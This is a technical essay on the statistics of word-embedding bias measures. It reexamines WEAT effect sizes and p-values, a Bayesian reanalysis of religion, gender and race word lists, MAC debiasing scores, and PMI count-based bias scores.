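The WEAT statistic, 0.049, is the difference between the X and Y words on set A minus their difference on set B. The X words are 0.033 higher than the Y words on A, so the difference on B must be about −0.016. The published interval for B, −0.03 to 0.009, doesn't quite fit this, because its midpoint is −0.0105. An interval from −0.04 to 0.009 would fit both the statistic and the p-value of 0.22, so the published −0.03 was probably truncated instead of rounded.

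One can also test the whole difference, A minus B, over pairs and over words. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures, and the last row assumes the population version of d.

| Quantity | One observation is | Difference | 95% interval | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | a pair | 0.033 | 0.0052 to 0.061 | 0.02 |
| B only | a pair | −0.016 | −0.03 (probably −0.04) to 0.009 | 0.22 |
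| A minus B | a pair | 0.049 | 0.010 to 0.088 | 0.015 |
| A minus B | a word | 0.049 | 0.015 to 0.083 | 0.008 |

The two tests nearly agree once they are applied to the same quantity. The test over words gives a slightly lower p-value because the scores in this example vary less than expected from the 0.08. Both intervals exclude zero, which is consistent with the permutation p-values of 0.011 and 0.0086.

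Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak write that the p-value of 0.02 from the raw data is "more than ten times higher" than the permutation p-value, but it is about twice as high. The 0.02 also comes from a test of A alone, whereas the permutation p-value comes from a test of A minus B. The like-for-like figure is 0.015.

The interval for d itself gives even more reason for caution. With eight words per set, a d of 1.27 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.6, so the true value could be below "medium" or twice the threshold for "large". Papers that report d to two decimal places seldom report this interval, though it is not difficult to compute. *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)*, an R package, offers bootstrapped versions of the tests with confidence intervals, as well as the permutation test.

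The true d in this example is zero, but the interval excludes it. A 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20, and Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak deliberately looked for such a case.

### How often chance alone gives 1.27

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak then simulated 10,000 new datasets from the same model without bias and computed the statistic and the effect size for each. They report that around 38 percent of the datasets had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27, and conclude that such a value is not strong evidence of bias. If the figure were right, it would be the most damaging result in the paper, since effect sizes between 1.2 and 1.3 are typical of published WEAT results.

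It can't be right for d as WEAT defines it. Recall that d is twice the correlation between set membership and association score. A d of 1.27 therefore means r = 0.635, and with eight words per set

t = 0.635 × √14 / √(1 − 0.635²) ≈ 3.1

on 14 degrees of freedom. In this simulation, the scores are independent and normal with equal variances, so the t distribution is exact. It gives a two-sided probability of about 0.8 percent. With the sample version of d it would be 0.6 percent.

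The published plots support this. In them, the example's *statistic*, 0.39, has a p-value of 0.01 in the same 10,000 datasets. That is about right, because without bias the statistic has a standard deviation of 0.16, so 0.39 is 2.4 standard deviations from zero, and chance produces a value that extreme about 1.5 percent of the time. But d is the statistic divided by eight and by the standard deviation of the 16 scores, which typically varies by less than a fifth from one dataset to the next. A statistic in the outer 1 or 2 percent therefore cannot produce an effect size that more than a third of the datasets exceed. The axis of the effect-size plot also runs to 5, although d cannot exceed 2.

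An extra factor of √8, about 2.8, would explain both oddities. If every simulated d were too large by that factor, about 39 percent would exceed 1.27, and the largest of the 10,000 would probably be a little over 4.5, close to the end of the plotted axis. This could happen if the simulation compared single words instead of means of eight, or if it averaged one time too many in the divisor. This explanation is a guess from the numbers, but it fits them closely. The 38 percent figure already appears in Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's preprint, and the journal's page for their article has no correction notice.

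The correct figure changes the conclusion. When there is no bias, an effect size of 1.27 with eight words per set occurs in only about one dataset in 120. It is the same evidence against chance as a p-value of 0.008.

A milder version of the claim holds. About one dataset in eight has a "large" effect size, positive or negative. Most of those effects are not significant, and a reader who also checks the p-value will not be misled by them.

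### Why the permutation test still works

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also argue that resampling from a small dataset tends to underestimate the population variance, which would make significant results too easy to get. That is a fair worry about a bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. But the procedure they call bootstrapping lists all the divisions of a fixed set of words, which makes it a permutation test, and permutation tests don't estimate the population variance.

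Without bias, the actual division of the words is no more likely to be extreme than any other, so it falls among the most extreme 5 percent in 5 percent of datasets, however the scores are distributed. Averaging each word's similarities first doesn't change this, because reshuffling whole words keeps each word's similarities together.

The number of attribute words doesn't affect the false-alarm rate either. With 800 attribute words per set instead of eight, the standard deviation of the association scores would be a tenth as large, but so would the typical difference between the two set means. Their ratio, d, would therefore have the same distribution, and a d of 1.27 would still occur in 0.8 percent of datasets. Averaging over more words increases d for a given raw difference, but when there is no bias, the raw differences shrink in proportion, so the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent.

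The paper's claim that pre-averaging "tends to manufacture false confidence" holds for effect size, because readers can infer little from a d of 1.27 about how far apart individual word pairs are. The claim does not hold for significance, at least in the simulation meant to support it.

### One pair or one word?

Testing the raw pairs worked well in the simulation because each of the 256 numbers was a separate random draw. Real similarities are not independent, because each target word appears in many pairs and any peculiarity in its vector affects all of them. Among 15 pairs that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak print from a real embedding, the three with "muslim" have cosine distances of 0.45, 0.52 and 0.88, and the two with "quran" have 1.12 and 1.18. These distances cluster by target word, although this is only an illustration because the attribute words also differ.

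A t-test on pairs ignores such clustering. If one name happens to be close to all eight pleasant words, the test counts this one fact about the name as eight separate observations, so the standard error comes out too small.

It helps to split the variation into two parts. Let σ be the standard deviation of single pairs around their word's own level, and let τ be the standard deviation of the words' true association scores within a set. With m attribute words in each attribute set, the variance of the observed scores is

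τ² + 2σ²/m

Adding attribute words shrinks only the second term. In the simulation τ was zero, so averaging could remove all the variation, and a standardized difference could grow with √m indefinitely (WEAT's d would approach its maximum of 2). When words really differ from each other, the growth levels off.

The next table quantifies this for eight target words per set and σ = 0.08. The two columns for d assume a true raw difference of 0.02 and give the value d would take with very long target lists. The last two columns assume a true difference of zero and τ = 0.03, and give the false positive rate of a test at the 5 percent level.

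| Attribute words per set | d if τ = 0 | d if τ = 0.03 | False alarms, testing pairs | False alarms, testing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 10% | 5% |
| 25 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 22% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.32 | 0.60 | 47% | 5% |

With eight attribute words, even modest differences between words double the pair test's false-alarm rate, and longer attribute lists raise it further. This happens because the test treats the extra pairs as additional data, although they add no target words. Averaging each word's pairs first solves this problem. Averaging inflates d, but it can still be the correct way to get a p-value. Switching to raw pairs would avoid the inflation but make the test misleading.

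The inflation should also be visible in real embeddings. In the 2017 study, the résumé names had an effect size of 1.50 with the longer lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with the shorter lists. The drop is in the expected direction, but the lists also contained different words, which alone could have caused it.

### The same problem in psychology

Experimental psychologists have dealt with both parts of this problem because they routinely collect many responses from each person and to each word. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, worked through a very large experiment in which 1,020 people decided whether strings of letters were words, and 420 of the strings were. People responded about 16 milliseconds faster when a similar string had flashed just before the word.

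Brysbaert and Stevens computed d for this effect in several ways. Single responses had a standard deviation of about 182 milliseconds, so on that scale d was only 0.087. When they first averaged each person's responses, d depended on how many words the person had seen:

| Words averaged per person | d |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 0.55 |
| 320 | 0.77 |
| 420 | 0.87 |

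These real data follow the √m rule. From the first row to the last, the number of words grows by a factor of 21 and d grows by a factor of 4.6, which is √21. Averaging over people instead, to get one mean for each word, gave a d as high as 1.24.

The choice of unit changed the effect size by a factor of 14 but left the strength of the evidence almost the same. The t statistic was about 28 over people's averages, about 25 over word averages, and 28.8 in a mixed-effects model, which analyses individual responses while allowing for differences between people and between words. Brysbaert and Stevens write that, as far as they know, nobody had pointed out this link between averaging and effect size before. They conclude that anyone who combines effect sizes from several studies has to account for the number of observations behind each average. The WEAT counterpart is the number of attribute words,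 so a d based on eight attribute words is not on the same scale as a d based on 25.

The psychologist H. H. Clark addressed the choice of unit for the *test* in 1973, in a critique of language research called "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers at the time often averaged over the words in an experiment and tested only whether the result would hold for new people. Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd (2016) explain in *Modeling stimulus variation in three common implicit attitude tasks* that such an analysis treats the words as fixed, so its conclusions extend to other people only if those people see exactly the same words. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a whole category of words, and for that purpose the standard errors are too small.

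Researchers responded by running two analyses, one with an average for each person and one with an average for each word. The second closely resembles what WEAT does with its target words. But each analysis ignores some variation, between words in the first and between people in the second. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments and found that, in extreme cases, either analysis could produce false alarms at ten or more times the intended rate.

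Wolsiefer and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring variation between stimuli, the words and pictures shown to participants, in the Implicit Association Test, the human test on which WEAT is based, and in two similar tasks. They had data from about 3,200 people per task on race, politics and self-esteem. In all nine comparisons, the usual analysis gave a larger test statistic than one that allowed for this variation, by about 60 percent on average (95% interval 11 to 109 percent). In the Implicit Association Test, differences between stimuli in the effect of interest made up no more than 0.04 percent of the random variation. These small differences mattered because most tasks used only 10 to 28 stimuli, and adding participants does not average out differences between stimuli.

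*A “names-as-fixed-effect fallacy” in studies of name-based racial discrimination* (Mitterer, 2022) shows that names can have the same effect. Mitterer reanalysed an experiment in which more than 250,000 people received emails under names that suggested the sender was Black or White. The original analysis found that people replied less often to the "Black" senders (p < 0.0001). But the study used only ten names, and when Mitterer allowed for differences between individual names, p rose to 0.087 for the general public and 0.155 for elected officials.

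His figures show why. On the log-odds scale of his model, the two groups of names differed by 0.108, while names within a group had a standard deviation of 0.09. With five names per group, that spread alone gives a standard error of 0.09 × √(2/5) = 0.057, so the difference is only 1.9 standard errors from zero, before counting any noise in the replies. The standardized difference between the names is 1.2, or about 1.03 on WEAT's scale. Kurita and colleagues got almost the same result, a non-significant effect size of 1.012, when they ran WEAT on GloVe with five names per set. Having a quarter of a million participants did not reduce the uncertainty from using so few names in the email study, and a larger training corpus or a longer list of adjectives would not reduce it in a WEAT with five names per set.

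### The attribute words are a sample too

WEAT uses one score per target word, which avoids treating the target words as fixed, but it still treats its attribute words as fixed because the permutation test never reshuffles them. A small p-value therefore supports a claim about these particular attribute words, while most researchers want to make a claim about pleasantness.

The choice of attribute words matters more when those words differ more among themselves. Suppose individual adjectives vary in how much closer they are to the X words than to the Y words, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Choosing eight adjectives for each attribute set then adds a standard error of 0.05 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.025. In the simulated example, the standard error from the target words is about 0.016. The combined standard error is 0.030, so the raw difference of 0.049 is no longer significant, with a p-value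 of about 0.1. The simulation contains no such variation, but real attribute words can easily differ this much or more, as they did when Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "door" with "curtain".

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) recommends mixed models with crossed random factors for data of this shape. Factors are crossed when every member of one sample is paired with every member of the other, as target and attribute words are in WEAT. Such a model answers the complaint about pre-averaging because it uses all the individual values. It also accounts for which values share a word, so it doesn't treat the 256 pairs as independent observations.

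One objection is that nobody draws names or adjectives at random from a defined population. Wolsiefer and colleagues reply that this is also true of participants, whom psychologists recruit wherever it is convenient. They argue that the analysis supports generalizing to other samples that researchers might have put together in a similar way. That standard is reasonable for lists of names but makes less sense for pronouns, where there may be no other words to choose.

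Researchers who use a crossed model still have to choose which standard deviation to divide by. Brysbaert and Stevens use a formula that adds up all the sources of variation, including that of single responses, which gives the 0.087. In a newer tutorial, *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, Brysbaert and Debeer (2025) find that partial eta squared, a popular standardized measure, is even less informative in mixed models than in traditional analyses, and they propose a different one. For WEAT, a divisor based on single pairs would at least stop d from growing with the length of the attribute lists. It would also make most published effects look much smaller, without changing the evidence for any of them.

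## Religion, gender and race word lists: a hierarchical Bayesian reanalysis

WEAT compares two groups at a time, so it cannot handle Judaism, Christianity and Islam together. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) proposed the Mean Average Cosine distance (MAC), a score that can, and used it to judge two methods of removing bias from an embedding. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak later reanalysed the same word lists with a Bayesian model that uses every word pair and compares stereotypes with ordinary words. They found much less evidence of bias than the published scores suggest. Part of this difference is justified, and part results from how they built the model.

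### MAC and the p-values for debiasing

The religion list has 15 target words, five for each religion, such as "rabbi", "church" and "quran". The 11 attribute words are stereotypes in three sets. "Greedy" and "cheap" belong to the Jewish set, "conservative" to the Christian set and "violent" to the Muslim set. MAC averages the cosine distances in two steps:

s(t, Aⱼ) = mean cosine distance from target word t to the words in set Aⱼ

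MAC = mean of s(t, Aⱼ) over all target words and all sets

Unrelated words should have a cosine distance of about 1, so Manzini and colleagues took a MAC below 1 as a sign of bias and a rise towards 1 as an improvement. They trained word2vec on Reddit posts and applied two debiasing methods. Roughly, hard debiasing finds the directions along which the words for the groups differ most and removes them from other words' vectors, while soft debiasing only weakens those directions.

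| Religion list, Reddit embedding | MAC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 0.859 | none |
| After hard debiasing | 0.934 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| After soft debiasing | 0.894 | 0.007 |

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak reprint these figures. The final version of the 2019 paper has a different value for hard debiasing, 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, but the change makes no practical difference.

The p-values come from a paired t-test, which compares each average s(t, Aⱼ) before debiasing with the same average afterwards. There are 15 × 3 = 45 such averages, so one can calculate confidence intervals from the p-values. Hard debiasing raised the mean distance by 0.075, and either p-value gives a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.10. Soft debiasing raised it by 0.035, with an interval of about 0.01 to 0.06.

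These intervals describe how far the distances moved. The null hypothesis is that debiasing left the average distance unchanged, which is implausible because debiasing deliberately alters the vectors. Rejecting it doesn't show that the embedding was biased before or that the bias is gone. Replacing every vector with random numbers would make the embedding useless, but it would also bring MAC close to 1, probably with a small p-value.

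The p-values also come from a single trained embedding. Manzini's code repository, *Debiasing Multiclass Word Embeddings*, contains five baseline word2vec embeddings, and all the published results use the first. The p-values do not show whether the other four would have produced the same shift.

### Stereotypes of different groups in one average

MAC compares each religious word with all three sets of stereotypes without distinguishing the word's own group from the others, so two thirds of the weight comes from stereotypes about other religions. Suppose the target words have an average distance of 0.65 from their own group's stereotypes and 0.95 from those of each other group. MAC is then (0.65 + 0.95 + 0.95)/3 = 0.85. A method that removed this stereotyping by moving all three averages to 0.85 would leave MAC unchanged and appear to have failed. Adding 0.08 to every distance would raise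 MAC and appear to reduce bias, even though the stereotyping would remain.

Real distances are just as mixed. Of the 15 pairs in Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's printed sample, the closest is "muslim" and "conservative", at 0.45, although "conservative" is in the Christian set. "Quran" and "dirty", which the word lists match, have a distance of 1.12, more than unrelated words should have.

### Ordinary words as a baseline

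MAC also has no baseline apart from the theoretical value of 1. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak therefore added two lists of control words and sorted every attribute into one of four kinds, depending on the target word:

- *associated*: a stereotype about the target word's own group, such as "greedy" for "rabbi"
- *different*: a stereotype about another group, such as "greedy" for "mosque"
- *neutral*: one of 226 words such as "ballpark", "recursion" and "tomato"
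- *human-related*: one of 85 words such as "walk", "breakfast" and "birthday"

The reanalysis added the human-related list because words about people's activities may lie closer to words for people even without a stereotype. If bias is present, the associated words should be closer than the other three kinds.

The neutral and human-related word lists were both chosen by intuition, and some of the words don't belong. The neutral list includes "eid", "epistles" and "parable", which are poor controls for a test about religion, and the human-related list includes "storage" and "annually". A few odd words among 226 barely affect an average, but researchers who reuse the lists should check that the words suit their topic.

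The controls show how often ordinary words would look suspicious by the standard of MAC. For religion, a MAC of 0.859 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.141. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak counted how many single pairs in the Reddit embedding had a similarity between −0.141 and 0.141, and did the same for the gender and race lists with their own thresholds. The remaining pairs lie beyond the threshold, in either direction:

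| Word list | Neutral | Human-related | Different | Associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 44% | 45% | 57% | 64% |
| Gender | 4% | 13% | 47% | 53% |
| Race | 54% | 33% | 61% | 67% |

For religion and race, about half of the neutral pairs are beyond the threshold. The gender figure is low mainly because the gender threshold is much wider. Words for men and women have an average distance of about 0.6 from the gender stereotypes, which puts the threshold at a similarity of about 0.4.

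This comparison is weaker evidence against MAC than it appears, because it applies a threshold taken from an average to single pairs. If neutral words had an average similarity of exactly zero to religious words, and single pairs had a standard deviation of 0.18, then 44 percent of the pairs would have similarities more than 0.141 from zero. Their average distance would be 1, well above 0.859. A fair baseline is the *mean* distance between the same target words and the neutral words, which the Bayesian model estimates.

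### The model step by step

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values that seem plausible before seeing the data. Combining it with the data gives a posterior, the distribution over the values that remain plausible afterwards. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak model each cosine distance as a draw from a normal distribution:

distance ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The mean μ depends on the target word w and the kind of attribute. Each target word has four means of its own: a_w for associated attributes, d_w for different ones, h_w for human-related ones and n_w for neutral ones. These word-level means come in turn from distributions for the whole list:

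a_w ~ Normal(ā, σ_a), and likewise for d_w, h_w and n_w

ā, d̄, h̄, n̄ ~ Normal(1, 0.3)

σ_a, σ_d, σ_h, σ_n ~ Exponential(2)

The model is hierarchical because it estimates values for individual target words and for the whole set at once. The overall mean ā is the average distance between target words and stereotypes about their own group, and σ_a measures how much this distance varies between target words.

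The two levels influence each other through partial pooling, which pulls each word's estimate towards the overall mean, and pulls harder when the word has little data. "Muslim" has only four associated attributes. Suppose their distances average 0.60, the overall mean is 0.85, single distances scatter around a word's mean with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the words' means have a standard deviation of 0.1. The weight on the word's own data is then

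0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²/4) = 0.5

and the estimate is about 0.73, halfway between the two. With 226 neutral words the weight would be 0.98, so the estimate would stay close to the word's own average. Partial pooling thus guards against reading too much into a few extreme distances.

The priors have little influence on the overall means, although Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak describe them as slightly sceptical because they centre on a distance of 1, where similarity is zero. With around 15 target words, the priors would pull the estimate for a list whose true mean is 0.6 towards 1 by less than 0.01. They also aren't sceptical about differences between kinds of attribute, which is where bias would show. The difference between two independent means, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, has a standard deviation of 0.42, so the prior probability of a gap of more than 0.05 between associated and neutral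 words is about 91 percent. The caution in the results therefore comes from the data and the structure of the model.

The reanalysis summarizes each posterior with an 89% highest posterior density interval, the narrowest range that contains 89% of the probability. For a bell-shaped posterior, this interval is about a fifth narrower than a 95% interval.

To check the fit, they simulated distances from the fitted model and compared them with the real ones. For one list on the Reddit embedding, 90 percent of the real distances fell inside the 89% prediction intervals and 55 percent inside the 50% intervals. (The title of the same plot in their preprint gives 89 and 49 percent.) By either pair of numbers, the model reproduces the overall scatter well. The check can't show whether distances that share a word are correlated, which affects the width of the intervals.

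### Results by word list

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak fitted the model to the GloVe, Google News and Reddit embeddings. Besides the lists for religion, gender and race, they used two tests from the 2017 WEAT study, flowers against insects and math against arts. They compared the kinds of attribute by checking whether the 89% intervals for the overall means overlap, a method they call a crude approximation.

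| Word list | Embedding | Associated and different | Stereotypes and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | all three | associated somewhat closer | neutral words barely further; human-related words furthest |
| Math, arts | Reddit | no systematic difference | no systematic difference |
| Religion | all three | associated not closer | little difference between the two control lists |
| Race | Google News, GloVe | associated not closer | little difference between the two control lists |
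| Race | Reddit | no clear difference | both control lists further |
| Gender | Google News, GloVe | about equal | neutral words much further; human-related words not further in GloVe |
| Gender | Reddit | about equal | both control lists much further, about 0.9 against 0.6 |

(They say that most of the math and arts words were missing from the other two embeddings. This is puzzling, because Caliskan and colleagues had run the same test on GloVe and Google News vectors.)

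The gap of 0.3 for gender on Reddit is the clearest pattern in the study, but it isn't a gender stereotype. The attributes are occupations stereotyped as male, such as "doctor" and "janitor", or female, such as "nurse" and "librarian". Words like "mother" and "uncle" are close to all of them, probably because the gendered words and the occupations both refer to people. MAC counts this closeness as bias, and the mistake is visible only when associated and different attributes are separated.

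The results vary widely between target words. The attributes nearest to "muslim" are mostly stereotypes about Muslims, followed by stereotypes about other religions, with the control words further away. The attributes nearest to "priest" are human-related words, and the rest show no clear order. For some target words, stereotypes about other groups are closer than stereotypes about their own. The word-level results are the best argument for the method, because an overall score would hide these differences.

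Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that, with word lists this short, there are usually "no strong reasons to claim the presence of systematic bias". But the harmless association in the flowers and insects test, which WEAT clearly detected, also shows up in the Bayesian model as only a small difference in cosine distance. A small difference on the religion list therefore can't establish that an embedding is free of religious stereotypes.

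The WEAT results and the Bayesian results are also more compatible than they look. For two groups of equal size, write XA for the mean similarity between the words in X and those in A, and so on. If A holds the stereotypes about X and B those about Y, then the gap between associated and different attributes is

(XA + YB)/2 − (XB + YA)/2 = [(XA − XB) − (YA − YB)]/2

which is half of WEAT's raw difference. The significant raw difference of 0.048 between young and old people's names, for example, would appear in the Bayesian model as a gap of 0.024. The plots for gender have an axis from about 0.4 to 1.0, on which 0.024 takes up 4 percent of the width, and two overlapping intervals would hide it completely. The comparison with neutral and human-related words asks something that WEAT does not, namely whether either stereotype is closer than words with no stereotype at all.

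### What hard debiasing changed

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also fitted the model to the Reddit embedding after hard debiasing. On the religion list, for which the p-value was about one in a million, the overall means for all four kinds of attribute moved close to where the neutral words had been, including the mean for human-related words, which had not needed debiasing. For "christian" and "jew", the order of associated and different attributes reversed. The stereotypes associated with "quran" ended up at a distance of more than 1 from it. For most target words the relative differences hardly changed, and "muslim" stayed as close as before to the stereotypes about Muslims, relative to other words.

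In the race results, the overall means for associated and different attributes became equal, but this apparent improvement came mainly from "asia" and "asian" moving much closer to stereotypes about *other* groups. On the gender list, the two kinds of stereotype shifted together and kept their positions relative to the target words, except for "hers".

The shares of pairs beyond the MAC threshold follow a similar pattern. After debiasing, the share of associated pairs for religion fell from 64 to 37 percent, slightly below the 41 percent of neutral pairs. For gender it fell only from 53 to 49 percent. For race, the share of human-related pairs rose from 33 to 45 percent, so debiasing made these ordinary words look worse.

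Manzini and colleagues had found a related problem themselves. Using Gonen and Goldberg's method, they looked up the 100 nearest neighbours of each profession in a list and counted how many leaned towards a given religion. They then correlated this count with how strongly the profession had leaned that way before debiasing. If debiasing had scattered the stereotyped words, the correlation should have dropped towards zero.

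| Religion word | Before debiasing | After removing one direction | After removing three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| jew | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| christian | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| muslim | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The correlations stayed high, and the first correlation for "jew" rose. Words with the same stereotype still clustered together after debiasing removed the direction that had defined it. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that this bias is "still not fully removed". They put this analysis in an appendix and used the MAC scores and p-values as the main evidence that debiasing worked.

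### Intervals that are too wide and too narrow

The conclusion that bias is mostly unproven is based on overlapping intervals, but requiring intervals not to overlap is a strict standard. Suppose two posteriors are independent, bell-shaped and equally wide. If their 89% intervals just touch, the probability that the higher mean really is higher is about 99%. If the intervals overlap by a quarter of their length, the probability is still about 95%. The posterior of the difference, ā − d̄, gives this probability directly and takes one line of code to compute from a fitted model. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak recommend such contrasts to anyone who insists on a single number, but they use overlap for their own comparisons.

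Even that posterior would be too wide here, because the model treats a word's four means as unrelated. Some target words are farther from attributes in general than others. Comparing distances within each word would cancel these differences, as a paired t-test does, but in the model they add uncertainty to every overall mean. Suppose the general distances of 15 target words have a standard deviation of 0.15, while the gap between associated and different attributes has a standard deviation of only 0.05 across words. The model's standard error for the overall gap is then at least 0.15 × √(2/15), or 0.055, compared with about 0.013 in a paired analysis. A true gap of 0.05 would be nearly four standard errors from zero in the paired analysis but less than one in the model. Adding a term for each target word's general distance would fix this.

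In comparisons with the controls, the model instead understates the uncertainty. It has no term for attribute words, so it treats the 15 distances between "terrorist" and the religious words as independent observations, as a t-test on raw pairs would. Suppose attribute words vary in their general distance with a standard deviation of 0.1. With only 11 stereotypes, the model then omits a standard error of 0.1/√11 = 0.03 from the comparison with neutral words. The gender gap of 0.3 on Reddit would still be clear after adding this error, but gaps of a few hundredths might not be.

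The missing term does less harm to comparisons between associated and different attributes. On the religion list, each stereotype counts as associated for five target words and as different for the other ten, so its general distance from the target words cancels out. A stereotype may still be especially close to all the words for one religion, and the model counts that closeness five times. The crossed models that Judd, Westfall and Kenny recommend have terms for both target and attribute words and would address both errors.

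Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also point to the width of the prediction intervals as a sign that the kind of attribute hardly matters. But a prediction interval describes where a single new distance might fall, and it stays wide no matter how much data there is. The 15 printed distances have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so an 89% prediction interval would extend about 0.37 on either side of the mean. If the 55 associated pairs were independent, the interval for their mean would extend only about 0.05 on either side. So a gap of 0.15 between two means could be well established and still help little in predicting the distance of one pair.

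### Replies to objections, and later work

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's method doesn't produce a single score, and they argue that looking for one is a mistake because any summary is easy to misread without its uncertainty. For anyone who still needs a number, they suggest the mean posterior difference between associated and human-related attributes, with some description of its uncertainty. For gender on Reddit that number would be about 0.3, but as the results for the different attributes show, it would measure how close words for people are to words for jobs. For claims about stereotypes, the difference between associated and different attributes is a better choice.

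Another objection is that longer word lists would also fix the older measures. The reanalysis partly agrees and recommends longer lists itself. But it cites Ethayarajh (2020), who used Bernstein bounds, which are worst-case limits on how far an average can stray from its true value. For the popular WinoBias dataset, this method requires more than 11,903 data points to support a claim of bias with 95 percent confidence. The reanalysis argues that Bayesian intervals are more practical because they work at any sample size. They do, but so do intervals from an ordinary t-test. The Bernstein method needs so much data because it assumes very little about the shape of the distribution, whereas both the t-test and the Bayesian model assume normal distributions.

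They also say that if a program built on an embedding treated groups unequally although their model found no bias in the embedding, they would conclude that the program's bias does not depend on differences in cosine similarity, and would not count it against the model. This is reasonable for a method that only estimates distances, but it means that their finding of little systematic bias is not evidence of how such programs behave. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, tested programs directly by applying hard and soft debiasing to embeddings and examining whether hate speech detectors then censored marginalized authors less often and caught more of the hate speech against them. They found that bias in the embeddings carries over into detection.

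Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak write that their method could in principle work on embeddings that change with context, but that they had not tried it. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) takes a different approach to the missing baseline in large language models. It measures how much closer sentences about social groups lie to positive or negative sentences, and compares the result with that of a reference model instead of with control words. By default, it still averages the results over sentences.

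Both the hierarchical model and the t-test on MAC treat the word vectors as exact, although the vector for a rare word is estimated from few occurrences in the text. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) introduces GloVe-V, a method that estimates the error in GloVe vectors and carries it through to bias scores. Researchers can then compute an interval for a score that covers both common and rare surnames, without dropping the rare ones.

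## Gender and occupations: testing over words or over the text

GloVe-V's intervals measure uncertainty from the text, whereas WEAT's permutation test measures uncertainty from the choice of words. They can lead to opposite conclusions about the same words. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2023) shows this by comparing embedding-based bias scores with a simpler score calculated from word counts. The scores agree fairly well, but almost none are significant under a permutation test, while almost all are significant under a test on the counts.

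### The comparison on Wikipedia

Valentini and colleagues trained GloVe and skip-gram vectors on the English Wikipedia of 2014, about 1.2 billion words. Skip-gram is the version of word2vec that predicts a word's neighbours. They also counted which words occurred within ten words of each other. For 44 occupations, they measured whether the job title was closer to eight female words (such as "she", "woman" and "daughter") or to eight male ones (such as "he", "man" and "son"). They correlated these scores with the percentage of US workers in each job who were women, as Caliskan and colleagues had done. They repeated the analysis on film and television subtitles.

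| Corpus | Correlation | Counts | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | plain | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia | weighted | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Subtitles | plain | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Subtitles | weighted | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The weighted correlations give less influence to occupations whose scores have large standard errors. With 44 occupations, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval from about 0.51 to 0.82, so the plain Wikipedia figures are effectively equal. (An earlier version of the paper, *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (2021), has 0.69 for counts and 0.71 for both embeddings.)

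The permutation test and the count-based test gave very different results for single occupations. Because each occupation is a single target word, the permutation test reshuffles the 16 gendered words instead of the target words. In the 2021 version, the permutation test with skip-gram vectors found only the two most female-leaning occupations significant, while the count-based test found most occupations significant. The 2023 version shows the same contrast for names that both women and men have, with only one name significant under the permutation test, even at a 10 percent threshold.

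This is partly due to the short word lists and partly to the correction for multiple testing. Valentini and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If only one of 44 occupations has a low p-value, it must be below 0.05/44, or about 0.001, to count as significant. That requires an effect size of about 1.5 on WEAT's scale.

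The permutation test also does not account for the pairing of the gendered words, such as "she" with "he" or "daughter" with "son". Suppose an occupation's similarities to the eight female words have a standard deviation of 0.10, as do its similarities to the eight male words, because pronouns and family words differ. Suppose also that the female word in each pair is more similar to the occupation by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across pairs. An unpaired test has a standard error of 0.10 × √(2/8) = 0.05, so the difference is one standard error from zero. A paired test has a standard error of 0.03/√8 = 0.011, so the same difference is nearly five standard errors from zero.

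The lack of significant occupations is therefore weak evidence that job titles are neutral. Hardly any of the scores are significant on their own, but the correlation of 0.70 across all 44 occupations would arise by chance about once in ten million times.

### A bias score from counts

The count-based score uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

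PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Here P(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur near each other, and the logarithm is the natural one. The definition also works for a whole list of words, by counting an occurrence of any word on the list. Let w be an occupation, A the female words and B the male words. Because P(w, A)/P(A) is the conditional probability P(w | A), the bias score simplifies:

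PMI(w, A) − PMI(w, B) = log [P(w | A) / P(w)] − log [P(w | B) / P(w)] = log [P(w | A) / P(w | B)]

The overall frequency of the occupation, P(w), cancels. This leaves the log of the ratio between the occupation's share of all words near female words and its share of all words near male words.

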